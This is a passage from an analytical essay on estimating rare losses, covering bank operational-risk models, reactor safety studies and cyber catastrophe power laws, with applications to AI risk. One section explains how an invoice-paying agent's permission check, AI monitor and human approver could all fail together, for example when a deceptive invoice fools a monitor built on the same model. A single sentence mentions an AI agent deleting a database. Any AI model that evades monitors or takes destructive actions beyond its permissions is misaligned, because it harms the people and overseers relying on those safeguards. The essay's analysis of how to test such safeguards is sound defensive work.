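To estimate the tail, banks could add other firms' losses to their own. Public databases collect these losses from the press, usually with some account of what went wrong, but miss most of the smaller ones. Banks could get reasonably complete data from a consortium, whose members pool their losses. The largest, ORX, had 65 member firms and about 350,000 losses when Ames and colleagues wrote. Members report every loss above €20,000, but ORX removes the names and descriptions before sharing the data, so banks could not see what had caused each loss.

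A bank also needs to scale losses from other banks to its own size, for example by multiplying each loss by (own size/other bank's size)^b. Suppose a bank ten times as large lost $50 million. If b is 1, the loss scales to $5 million, if b is 0.25 it scales to $28 million, and if b is 0 it stays at $50 million. In their *Interagency Guidance on The Advanced Measurement Approaches for Operational Risk* (2011), the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS told banks to support their scaling with evidence. That was difficult with consortium data, because ORX removes the name of the bank that had the loss, so other banks can't look up its size.

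Operational losses probably don't grow in simple proportion to a bank's size. *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky* (Curti, Frame and Mihov, 2020) found that the largest US bank holding companies lose more per dollar of size than other large ones do. Scaling up a smaller bank's yearly losses in proportion would therefore understate those of the largest banks. But the finding covers total losses, which depend on both the number of losses and the size of each, so it doesn't determine the value of b for a single loss.

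Some outside losses shouldn't count towards a bank's estimate at all. After banks paid billions in penalties for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, those penalties entered the shared data and raised the capital required of banks that had never helped to set the rate. Because the records were anonymous, those banks had little basis for contesting them. Commerzbank once reported a lower capital ratio partly because outside databases had added other banks' damage claims, a result that GlobalCapital's *The madness of operational risk* called "bizarre". Still, regulators had good reason to forbid banks from dropping large losses at will, since doing so would always make the estimated risk look lower.

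### A scenario workshop, step by step

Banks asked their own staff to estimate losses they had never experienced. Of 42 banks surveyed, 38 held workshops for this purpose, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)*.

Before a workshop, the risk department sent business managers and specialists data on internal and external losses. A facilitator then described a specific event and asked whether it could happen at their bank, how often, and what it would cost. *Scenario Analysis in the Measurement of Operational Risk Capital* (Dutta and Babbel, 2010) gives an example in which another institution has lost $50 million to external fraud. The group considers its own bank's circumstances and estimates a loss of $20 million once every ten years. It could also give a range, such as $15 million to $25 million.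 Someone recorded the group's reasoning, and people outside the group challenged it.

An analyst then has to fit a curve to the experts' answer. Suppose the bank has 20 losses of this type a year, half of them below $100,000, and the experts expect a loss above $20 million once in ten years. That is 1 loss in 200. Only one lognormal curve has half of all losses below $100,000 and 1 in 200 above $20 million. A thousand years contain 20,000 losses, and on that curve 1 loss in 20,000 exceeds about $300 million. The bank therefore holds capital for a loss fifteen times as large as the one the experts discussed, although none of them considered a loss of that size.

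Small mistakes at this step can greatly distort the capital estimate. Dutta and Babbel found that banks had been adding scenarios to their internal data as if they were ordinary losses. With five years of data, this treats a once-in-ten-years event as a once-in-five-years event, and capital in the example rises from $300 million to about $705 million. They blame these inflated frequencies for capital figures that could reach 1,000 times the value of the firm. The same scenario also produces a lower estimate at a bank with more frequent losses. If a bank has 50 losses a year, the $20 million loss is one in 500, and the curve gives about $190 million.

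Other banks asked for a most likely loss and a worst loss, then placed the most likely loss at the 50th percentile of the curve and the worst at the 99th or higher. The word "worst" doesn't specify a percentile, and the estimate depends heavily on which one the bank chooses. If the most likely loss is $100,000 and the worst is $20 million, placing the worst at the 99th percentile gives a once-in-a-thousand-year loss of $705 million, while placing it at the 99.9th gives $79 million.

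The experts' answers were also prone to bias. People who start from a number tend to stay too close to it (anchoring), and BIS warned that this leads them to understate extreme losses. In the example, a group that anchored on a past loss and answered $10 million instead of $20 million would cut capital from $300 million to $105 million. People also overestimate the frequency of events that are recent or that they experienced themselves. Managers may lower their estimates because they know that a severe scenario means more capital. People given a set of loss bands tend to spread probability evenly across them, so the choice of bands affects the result.

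Formal protocols for expert judgement try to limit such errors, but only 40% of the 42 banks explicitly addressed overconfidence, 33% addressed motives and 26% addressed anchoring.

Some evidence supported the workshops' estimates. At many banks, scenarios above €10 million outnumbered actual losses of that size by about 20 to 1, yet the two implied broadly similar frequencies of large losses. But some of this agreement was built in, because about 90% of the banks had used their internal losses to prepare the scenarios. There was also hardly any data for checking estimates of losses above €100 million.

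### Combining the four inputs

The fourth input, on business environment and controls, included staff turnover, audit findings and system downtime. These can change before any loss occurs, but nobody had a good way to convert them into dollars. Banks mostly used them to adjust the model's result.

The table shows the median share of capital that came directly from each of the other inputs. The shares don't add up to 100% because they are medians across banks.

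| Region | Losses of €5 million or more per bank, over three years | Scenarios | External losses | Internal losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1.6 | 84% | none reported | 15% |
| Australia | 4.4 | 50% | 27% | 16% |
| Europe | 17 | 64% | 38% | 36% |
| North America | 32 | 33% | 37% | 50% |

Japanese banks had almost no large losses on record, so they based their capital estimates mainly on expert opinion. But European banks relied more on scenarios than Australian banks did, despite having four times as many large losses, so scarce data doesn't fully explain the use of scenarios. US regulators distrusted scenarios as a direct input because hypothetical losses are hard to combine credibly with real ones. They suggested using scenarios in a separate model to check the main one.

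Many banks calculated one figure from data and another from scenarios, then chose a number in between. Dutta and Babbel say this choice was typically a matter of "purely qualitative judgment".

Bayesian inference is more disciplined because it revises a prior belief by a fixed rule as data arrive. Suppose experts expect a certain fraud once in ten years, and the bank gives their opinion the same weight as ten years of observation with one fraud. After five more years without a fraud, the estimate falls to one in 15 years. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (2009) applies the method to internal losses, external losses and expert opinion together, and reports that it gives stable estimates. Part of that stability comes from the prior, and the bank still has to judge whether the experts' opinion deserves the weight of ten years of observation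 or two.

Weighting the data sources cannot recover losses that are missing from all of them. *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009) points out that loss data seldom include companies that collapsed. Those companies' losses matter most for estimating rare, very large losses.

### Fragile models and a run of fines

Ames and colleagues give a disguised example from a US bank that fitted a lognormal curve to one group of losses. Many pairs of parameters fitted almost equally well. Depending on the pair, the bank needed $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion of capital, and it could not tell from the data which figure to use. In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data* (2009), Cope, Mignola and colleagues had already examined whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the internal and external data available. They found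 many of the problems "insurmountable" and proposed changing the rules.

Sorting losses into groups made the estimates even less stable. Rigging LIBOR, for example, could count as internal fraud or as a bad business practice. The same large loss might barely change the required capital if assigned to one group but multiply it if assigned to another, so the choice of category could matter more than the fitting method.

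After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators fined financial institutions $31.3 billion in 2012, $43.4 billion in 2013 and $61.7 billion in 2014. The models generally treated losses as independent, but careless mortgage lending, a single widespread practice, had produced a great many legal claims.

A rough comparison shows that a single legal case could cost more than the average large bank's capital for all operational losses combined. Sixteen large banks outside the US reported a total of $737 billion of operational risk-weighted assets in 2012. At Basel's 8% minimum, that means about $59 billion of capital, or $3.7 billion per bank. BNP Paribas, one of the sixteen, agreed in 2014 to pay US authorities $8.97 billion for sanctions violations. It was bigger than most of the other banks, so its estimate may well have been above the average. One such loss also doesn't refute a 99.9% estimate,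 because sixteen banks have about a 15% chance of at least one thousand-year loss in a decade.

After a big loss, banks usually tighten their controls, as Replit did after its agent deleted a database. The banks' models reflected only the loss, so capital rose just as the risk had probably fallen. Banks widely believed that US regulators would let scenarios and control indicators raise capital but never lower it. By 2014, operational risk made up a median of 24% of risk-weighted assets at eight US banks, compared with an average of 13% at sixteen foreign banks in 2012. Ames and colleagues thought stricter US models were a more likely explanation for the gap than US banks having twice the risk.

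### Why the Basel Committee gave up on the models

In March 2016 the Committee proposed to replace all its methods for operational risk with one formula. It objected that banks' models were complex and built too differently for anyone to compare the results. Supporters of modelling were "disappointed, to say the least", according to *Regulator of the year* (2016), an article in Risk.net. The Committee adopted a revised version of the formula in December 2017.

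The formula starts from a measure of a bank's size that draws on its income and expenses. Basic capital is 12% of the first €1 billion of that measure, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of the rest. The bank then multiplies basic capital by

ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

where BIC is the basic capital and LC is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational loss over ten years. When the two are equal, the multiplier is 1. If the bank's losses then double, it rises to 1.24. By contrast, doubling the number of losses in the single-loss approximation raises capital by 78% when alpha is 1.2. National regulators may also fix the multiplier at 1, as the EU has done, and then past losses have no effect at all. The formula contains no tail exponent. It gives every bank a comparable number by no longer trying to estimate that bank's thousand-year loss.

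Defenders of the AMA objected to the 2016 version. In *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (2016), Peters, Shevchenko and Hassani called it unstable and insensitive to risk, and wanted the Committee to keep banks' models but standardise them. Staff at the banks Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse argued in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016) that the 2016 version breaks the link between what managers do and how much capital the bank needs.

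In the US, better controls already rarely led to a lower capital requirement. Defenders of modelling have a stronger case when they say it improved risk management. Despite their criticism, Ames and colleagues found that scenario workshops often produced new ideas for controls, and that collecting loss data made staff more aware of the risks. Australia's bank regulator was praised in 2016 for making the business case for modelling and scenarios even as their role in capital rules was ending. A workshop can uncover a missing approval step regardless of whether the right capital figure is $500 million or $5 billion.

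### Lookalike distributions for AI

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes to use the banks' methods for AI systems that have almost no loss history. The idea is to borrow a distribution from a similar process without AI, such as conventional warehouse automation, and add a small chance of something much worse:

F_AI(t) = (1 − epsilon) × F(t) + epsilon × F_Z(t)

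F(t) is the probability that the borrowed process produces a loss or delay of at most t. F_Z(t) is the same probability for an extreme failure, whose loss or delay follows a heavy-tailed distribution with shape xi. Epsilon is the probability that any one task, such as picking an order, fails in this extreme way. Far out in the tail, xi is 1 divided by the tail exponent alpha, so a larger xi means a heavier tail. Perrier suggests that experts choose epsilon and xi until there are data on the AI system itself.

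Perrier demonstrates the approach on an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Picking takes 10 time units on average without AI. With AI it usually takes 8, but there is a 2% chance that the time is drawn from a Pareto tail. The simulation compares the business with no AI, with AI in picking only and with AI in all three stages. It links the stages with a copula, which joins separate distributions so that bad results tend to coincide, and with a Markov chain, which moves the business between working and failed states with set probabilities.

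| AI use | Copula: 95% value at risk | Copula: 95% expected shortfall | Markov chain: 95% value at risk | Markov chain: 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 50.5 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Picking only | 37.8 | 44.8 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| All stages | 30.6 | 63.1 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

With the copula, using AI everywhere lowers value at risk but raises expected shortfall, so a firm that looked only at value at risk would miss the larger average loss in the tail. Using AI only in picking makes bad outcomes milder under the copula but more severe under the Markov chain. The simulation can't show which result is right because all its inputs are assumptions.

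One of those assumptions fails to make extreme AI forecast errors larger than ordinary ones. An ordinary error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, while an extreme error averages only 3.74. An error above 20 points is less likely in the extreme case (0.6%) than in the ordinary one (2.3%). The copula version also appears to add the forecast error, a percentage, to the picking and delivery times, so a forecast that is too low can cancel out a long delay. The larger expected shortfall with AI in all three stages therefore can't be explained by extreme forecast errors.

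The mixture formula itself is sound, and it makes plain how much depends on epsilon and xi. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a year and its extreme failures follow a Pareto tail that starts at $10,000. The single-loss approximation gives these values at 99.9%:

| Chance that a task fails in an extreme way | xi = 0.5 | xi = 0.8 | xi = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $316,000 | $2.5 million | $10 million |
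| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $15.8 million | $100 million |

By the rule of three, 30,000 clean tasks would put a 95% upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on epsilon, but they would not bound xi. Xi matters more here because raising it from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the estimate by at least 32, while a tenfold increase in epsilon multiplies it by at most 10.

If experts choose xi, their choice is subject to the same biases as their estimates in a scenario workshop. Perrier's appendix sketches an alternative, which is to ask a large language model for made-up outcomes and fit the curve to those. The sample request is for five forecast errors from a system that is usually accurate but occasionally far off. The person writing the request has therefore already described the pattern of errors, and the model can only return a version of it. Five draws are also too few, because if each has a 2% chance of being an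 extreme error, there is a 90% chance that five random draws would contain none.

Real data would be better, and Perrier proposes refitting the curve as they arrive. The fit should improve quickly for ordinary delays but very slowly for the tail, since an agent with one extreme failure a year would take a century to produce 100. Firms could shorten the wait by pooling their loss data, as banks do through ORX, but they would need a way to scale one another's losses.

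## Reactor accident estimates and the accidents that followed

In 1972, the US government commissioned an estimate of how often a nuclear reactor might melt down. Banks had losses to pool, but the two types of reactor common in the US had never had a meltdown. By 1975 they had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). By the rule of three, that record shows only that meltdowns happen less than about once in 67 reactor-years.

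An earlier study, from 1957, estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around 1 in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, replaced the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed a team of about 60 people over three years. A reactor's core melts only if several things go wrong in sequence. The team had no record of meltdowns, but it had records of failures in pumps, valves and pipes, so it estimated how often each part failed and combined the figures.

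### One accident, step by step

An event tree begins with a fault and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. One of the study's trees begins with a break in the cooling system equivalent to a hole half an inch to two inches wide, which the team expected once in 1,000 reactor-years. Emergency pumps must then inject water to keep the core from overheating, and the system must later switch to recirculating the water.

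The published results imply that injection fails 9 times in 1,000 and recirculation 6 times in 1,000. Multiplying by the frequency of the break gives 9 meltdowns per million reactor-years from injection failure and 6 from recirculation failure. After adding other paths to meltdown and allowing for uncertainty, the team attributed about 20 meltdowns per million reactor-years to these small breaks, more than to any other starting event in this type of reactor.

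Analysts estimate the probability that a safeguard fails with a fault tree, which works backward from the failure to its possible causes. If two causes must occur together, an "and" gate joins them and analysts multiply their probabilities. If either cause is enough alone, an "or" gate joins them and analysts add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small.

Suppose recirculation fails if two pumps both fail, or if an operator sets the valves wrongly. With invented figures of 3 in 100 for each pump and 5 in 1,000 for the operator, the pumps contribute 0.9 in 1,000 and the total is 5.9 in 1,000. Perfect pumps would lower the total only to 5 in 1,000. In the study's own analysis of recirculation after a large pipe break, the failure probability also depended mostly on human error.

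Adding up all the sequences gave one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year for a fleet of 100 reactors. The failure rates behind this figure were uncertain, generally by a factor of 10 or 100. The team combined these uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws each rate at random from its range. The final probabilities were uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the estimate for a core melt ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

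To estimate severity, the team evaluated 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population. The most likely meltdown would cause less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. The probability per reactor-year was 1 in 100,000 for damage of $150 million, 1 in a million for $1 billion, and 1 in a billion for the maximum of $14 billion. The tail exponent is about 1.2 between the first two of those points and 2.6 between the last two. Unlike a Pareto tail, the tail gets lighter as damage increases, presumably because a core holds a limited amount of radioactive material and a limited number of people live downwind.

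### The Lewis review

In 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group included past critics and defenders. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, supported the use of event and fault trees. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated range was too narrow.

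One reason was that some of the failure distributions rested on only a few observations. The team had also studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the range. Many of the 98 lacked an automatic pump shutdown that cut the estimated risk of one kind of meltdown tenfold.

The power industry's side accepted that the study's range was too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

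In their review, Lewis and colleagues were harshest about the estimate for control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, the chance that three neighbouring rods all fail is one in a trillion. If all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does, the chance is one in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of the two and got one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, which is 500 times as high.

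They preferred an estimate based on experience. In 659 reactor-years there had been one failure of the whole shutdown system, found during a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks, so the system would be out of order about 0.006% of the time. That is four to five times the study's estimate of the chance that the system fails when needed.

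### When safeguards fail together

The control rod problem is an example of common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. A much more serious case occurred at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, seven months before the final study appeared. Human error started a fire, which damaged the cables of safety systems that should have been independent. The plant had broken the rules for keeping those cables apart.

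Seven of the eleven relief valves, which keep the pressure low enough for pumps to add water, failed early in the fire. The other four failed after five and a half hours. The only pump then adding water to the reactor was meant for another purpose and was too small to be enough in the long term. The staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

Multiplying failure probabilities as if they were independent can badly understate the risk of an accident. Suppose an accident requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. If a fire in their shared cables also disables all three once in 10,000 times, the probability of an accident rises to about 101 in a million. Adding a fourth safeguard on the same cables would reduce it only to about 100 in a million.

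A common cause such as a fire can also defeat all three of a plant's safeguards the first time it occurs, with no near misses as a warning. If the safeguards failed independently, the first two would fail together about 100 times for every accident, so the plant would have many near misses to learn from.

Rasmussen's team had looked for shared causes at every stage of the analysis, but Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that it had found them all. The study had not singled out fire as an important cause of accidents. The team later calculated a 1 in 300 chance that the Browns Ferry fire would have melted the core. It treated the failure time of the last four valves as random, although they had failed because they ran out of compressed air. The reviewers pointed out that the same reasoning would give a car that goes 250 miles on one tank of fuel a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the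 next.

### Omitted sequences and human error

The study team acknowledged that nobody could prove its list of accidents complete, but considered it unlikely that it had missed one that would change the overall risk much. It judged that earthquakes, floods and tidal waves would add little to that risk. It did not fully cover sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate the probability.

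Lewis and colleagues disagreed about how much the missing sequences mattered. Some thought these sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor at most. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the meltdown rate was far below the upper limit set by operating experience.

Human behaviour was hard to model in the trees because staff can make an accident better or worse. The reviewers thought the study had probably underrated operators' ability to improvise, as they did at Browns Ferry, but might also have missed sequences in which their mistakes had serious consequences. They saw no way to weigh these two errors against each other. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry, has argued that reactor risk assessments assume far fewer worker mistakes than operating experience shows.

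### Comparing the estimate with accidents

In March 1979, six months after the review, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, a tsunami flooded its backup generators, and three reactors melted.

The table compares these accidents with the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 and its upper limit of 1 in 4,000. The reactor-years are rounded and cover only the two reactor types that Rasmussen studied. Chernobyl had a different design, so it does not count.

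| Record | Reactor-years | Meltdowns | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 | Chance at 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, up to Three Mile Island | 300 | 1 | 1.5% | 7% |
| US, to date | 4,000 | 1 | 18% | 63% |
| World to 2011, Fukushima counted once | 10,000 | 2 | 9% | 71% |
| World to 2011, each reactor counted | 10,000 | 4 | 0.2% | 24% |

The first row exaggerates the accident rate because it stops counting reactor-years at the accident, and this makes the study look worse than it should. The longer US record has one meltdown in 4,000 reactor-years, which gives a 95% interval from about 1 in 158,000 to 1 in 720. That is consistent with the study's central estimate, but also with a wide range of other rates.

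The worldwide accident record makes the central estimate very hard to defend if Fukushima counts as three separate meltdowns, but not if it counts as a single event. Counting it once is better for this test, because the calculation assumes independent events and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. But an insurer with policies on all three reactors would still have had three losses. The study also covered only American plants, so there was never a strong basis for applying its figure to Japan.

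More operating experience would settle the matter slowly. By the rule of three, a fleet of 100 reactors would have to run for 600 years without a meltdown to show that the rate is below 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

### Weak points found in advance

The method did better at finding weak points. In one design, two valves in series separated the reactor's cooling system, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from emergency pipework built for only 600. One valve could fail open without anyone noticing, leaving only the other to protect the pipework. If that one failed too, the pipework would almost certainly burst and release radioactivity outside the containment building. The team put the probability at 4 in a million per reactor-year and calculated that testing each valve monthly would cut it by a factor of about 20. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors.

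The study also ranked small breaks and human error among the important contributors to risk. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this ranking. At Three Mile Island the following year, a relief valve stuck open, which had much the same effect as a small break, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The ranking had been useful even though nobody could confirm the estimate of total risk. The NRC says this kind of probabilistic analysis now plays a major role in reactor regulation.

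### The nuclear insurers' record

Insurers began covering reactors in the 1950s, with even less operating history than Rasmussen had. Trout and colleagues list commercial nuclear power among the technologies that insurance helped develop. But the insurers' early results, however good, could not have shown that they had estimated the risk well.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers covered the first $60 million of liability for an accident, and the federal government covered up to $500 million more. The worst case in that year's study was a $7 billion loss, so private insurers were pricing less than 1% of that loss.

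Their record was also weak evidence about the chance of a meltdown. If a meltdown used up the $60 million limit, the risk of one would add $3,000 a year to the fair premium for each reactor at a yearly probability of 1 in 20,000, and $15,000 at 1 in 4,000. The chance of 1,000 reactor-years without a meltdown is 95% at the lower probability and 78% at the higher one. An insurer charging either price would probably have made money and had no reason to think the price was wrong.

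### An agent's safeguards

An agent that pays invoices might have three safeguards: a permission check that limits what it can do, a monitor (a second AI model that looks for suspicious payments) and a person who approves large payments. An event tree would start with a wrong payment and follow it through each safeguard. A firm can draw the tree before it has any failure rates and use it to look for faults that would defeat more than one safeguard.

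If the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, a deceptive invoice may fool both. Buying the monitor from a different company may not help, because three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. The reviewer may approve a payment because the monitor raised no alarm, or may see only the agent's own summary of the invoice. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, warn that simple ways of combining AI safety arguments often assume the arguments are independent.

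A broken monitor can go undetected, as the valve failure did, because a working monitor with nothing to report also raises no alarms. The firm can tell them apart by regularly submitting fake payments that the monitor should stop. If the monitor catches 3,000 in a row, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 1 in 1,000 for payments of that kind. An even better test is to send fake payments through all three safeguards and count how often they fail together, because the firm then doesn't have to assume that they fail independently. No one could test a reactor's safeguards this way, because it would mean repeatedly starting real accidents. However, the firm can run only as many of these combined tests as the human reviewer has time for, and the reviewer may become more careful after learning about them.

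Reactor parts change slowly, which is a large advantage over agents when estimating risk. The two plants in the study used designs started in 1966 and began operating in the 1970s, and the team could use failure records for similar parts in other industries. But a single model update can change both the agent and the monitor, so the firm then has to repeat its tests.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to estimate. Rasmussen's team could leave out most sabotage and still have a useful study of accidents, but fraud is one of the main risks for an agent that pays invoices. Someone trying to steal money will keep changing the invoice until it passes all three safeguards.

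## Fitting a power law to cyber catastrophes

Cyber insurers regularly deal with persistent attackers and have thousands of claims to learn from, but hardly any of those claims come from catastrophes, single events that hit a great many companies at once. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses the sizes of smaller events to estimate how often huge ones should happen. The method is a version of peaks over threshold, a standard tool of extreme value theory.

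### Peaks over threshold

The analyst chooses a high threshold u, sets aside every loss below it and fits a curve to the excesses, the amounts by which the remaining losses exceed u. The analyst then follows the curve out to losses larger than any in the data. The curve is the generalised Pareto distribution. For a loss X that is above u,

P(X − u > y) ≈ (1 + xi × y/sigma)^(−1/xi)

Sigma sets the scale of the excesses and xi sets the shape of the tail. If xi is positive, the tail behaves like a Pareto tail with an alpha of 1/xi. If xi is zero, the excesses follow an exponential distribution. If xi is negative, the largest possible loss is u − sigma/xi.

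Analysts use this curve because of a theorem that Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved in the 1970s. Under mild conditions, the excesses over a threshold approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises, whatever the distribution looks like in the middle. The theorem does for extremes roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the form of the tail.

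Suppose 25 losses a year exceed $100,000, and the fit gives a sigma of $80,000 and a xi of 0.8. A century then contains 2,500 such losses. The size that 1 in 2,500 of them exceeds is

u + (sigma/xi) × (2,500^xi − 1)

which comes to $52 million. If xi is 0.6, it is $14.5 million.

In its basic form, the method assumes that losses are independent and come from a single, unchanging distribution. The theorem also describes only the limit, so it doesn't give a threshold above which the approximation is good. Some distributions converge very slowly. The excesses of a bell curve should eventually look exponential (xi = 0), but *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) explains that in practice the fitted xi is always negative.

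### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold biases the extrapolation because ordinary losses shape the curve, but raising it too far leaves few losses to fit and makes the estimate very uncertain. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and found none entirely satisfactory. They point out that most data change gradually from ordinary to extreme, so there is no correct threshold.

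A well-known example is a set of 154 measurements from the River Nidd in England. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) shows that low thresholds give a xi of about 0.5 for these data, which implies a very heavy tail with no upper limit. High thresholds give about −0.5, which implies that the river has a maximum flow. The paper also finds that error ranges are much too narrow if the analyst treats the chosen threshold as certain, as is usual.

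The estimate also depends on the form of the curve. Belzile and Davison estimated the daily summer rainfall that Padova should exceed once in 100 years, using 139 summers of data, a much longer record than exists for cyber losses. The 14 procedures that used the full generalised Pareto curve gave between 108 and 125 millimetres, while the 21 that extrapolated with a pure power law gave between 48 and 348.

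### Counting victims instead of dollars

Henderson and colleagues started with cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used one of Google's Gemini models to classify each claim, based on its description, as a one-off loss or part of a wider event, and to name the event. After dropping events with only one victim, they had over 150 events and more than 5,000 claims.

They then checked 300 of the claims that the model had assigned to wider events and found four errors. They found none among 300 claims labelled as one-offs. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the one-off claims could still belong to a wider event. If there were 100,000 one-off claims, as many as 1,000 claims could be missing, a lot compared with the 5,000 in the dataset.

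The claims did not give usable dollar losses because an insurer pays only the part of a loss between the deductible and the policy limit, and open claims often contain placeholder amounts. The researchers therefore measured each event by its number of victims, meaning organisations that filed at least one claim. They gave victims more weight in years with fewer claims.

Four events in the period cost $1 billion or more, and all four were among the top ten by weighted victims. The data theft through the file-transfer program MOVEit ranked first, the attack on the US health payments company Change Healthcare second, the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike third, and the attack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, seventh. So the expensive events do have high victim counts, though Henderson and colleagues accept that two events with equal counts could differ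 tenfold in cost.

### A plausible curve with plausible rivals

The researchers fitted a pure power law, which is the generalised Pareto curve with sigma fixed at xi times u. They chose the threshold with a procedure that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman published in 2009. It fits a power law above each of many thresholds and keeps the threshold with the smallest gap between the fitted curve and the data. According to Belzile and Davison, later work found that this procedure tends to set the threshold too high.

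The best fit had a density exponent of 1.74, where the density describes how common events of a given size are. The chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly, with an exponent one lower, so the tail exponent alpha is 0.74. Events with at least ten times as many victims are therefore 10^0.74, or 5.5, times rarer. Mistaking 1.74 for alpha would give a factor of 55.

An alpha of 0.74 is in line with earlier estimates. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found an alpha of 0.7 for the number of victims per data theft, among thefts with more than 70,000 victims. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) cites two studies of cyber losses that put alpha between 0.6 and 0.7.

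To test the fit, Henderson and colleagues simulated many datasets from the fitted power law and refitted each one. In 52.4% of them, the gap between curve and data was larger than in the real dataset, giving a p-value of 0.524. This is well above 0.1, their cut-off for calling a power law plausible. The result means that the data look like a typical sample from the fitted power law, not that the power law has a 52% chance of being right. The data could look typical of other curves as well.

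Henderson and colleagues also tried two alternatives to the pure power law: a lognormal, and a power law with an exponential cut-off, which makes events beyond a certain size very rare. On average over 10,000 resampled datasets, both fitted slightly better than the pure power law, but the differences were far too small to be statistically significant. The researchers kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. That is reasonable for a stress test, as long as nobody treats the result as a finding about the tail.

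### Return periods up to a thousand times MOVEit

The researchers refitted the power law to each of the 10,000 resampled datasets and calculated return periods for events of several sizes. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the return period for each event size.

| Size compared with MOVEit | Mean return period (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.2 | 2.9 |
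| 10 times | 27.8 | 40.2 |
| 100 times | 205.9 | 621.0 |
| 250 times | 474.1 | 1,904.4 |
| 1,000 times | 906.1 | 4,486.4 |

Return periods can't be negative, so a standard deviation three times the mean means that a few fits with extremely long return periods raise the average. If the return periods for the event 100 times as large as MOVEit followed a lognormal distribution, half of them would be below 65 years.

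Averaging return periods also makes an event look rarer than the fits imply. Suppose two equally credible fits give return periods of 50 and 362 years. Their average is 206 years, but the average yearly probability, which an insurer needs to set a premium, is 1.1%, or once in 88 years.

The average return period in the last row looks too low. If every fit is a power law, the average has to rise at least as steeply at the bottom of the table as it does further up. Extrapolating from the rows for 100 and 250 times gives at least 1,670 years for the largest event.

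### The 24 catastrophes since 1998

Henderson and colleagues compared their results with a list of 24 cyber catastrophes that Johansmeyer compiled in *Rewriting History* (2026). Johansmeyer, a doctoral researcher who also works in reinsurance, included events since 1998 that had many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. He advised Henderson and colleagues on their paper, so the comparison is not fully independent.

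The power law doesn't match the recorded losses well. Johansmeyer puts the cost of MOVEit at $1 billion, so an event ten times as large would cost $10 billion. Under the power law, an event that large would happen about once every 28 years. Henderson and colleagues counted nine in the 28 years from 1998, and Johansmeyer's final table seems to contain ten. If such events happened independently and averaged one every 28 years, the chance of nine or more in that period would be about 1 in a million.

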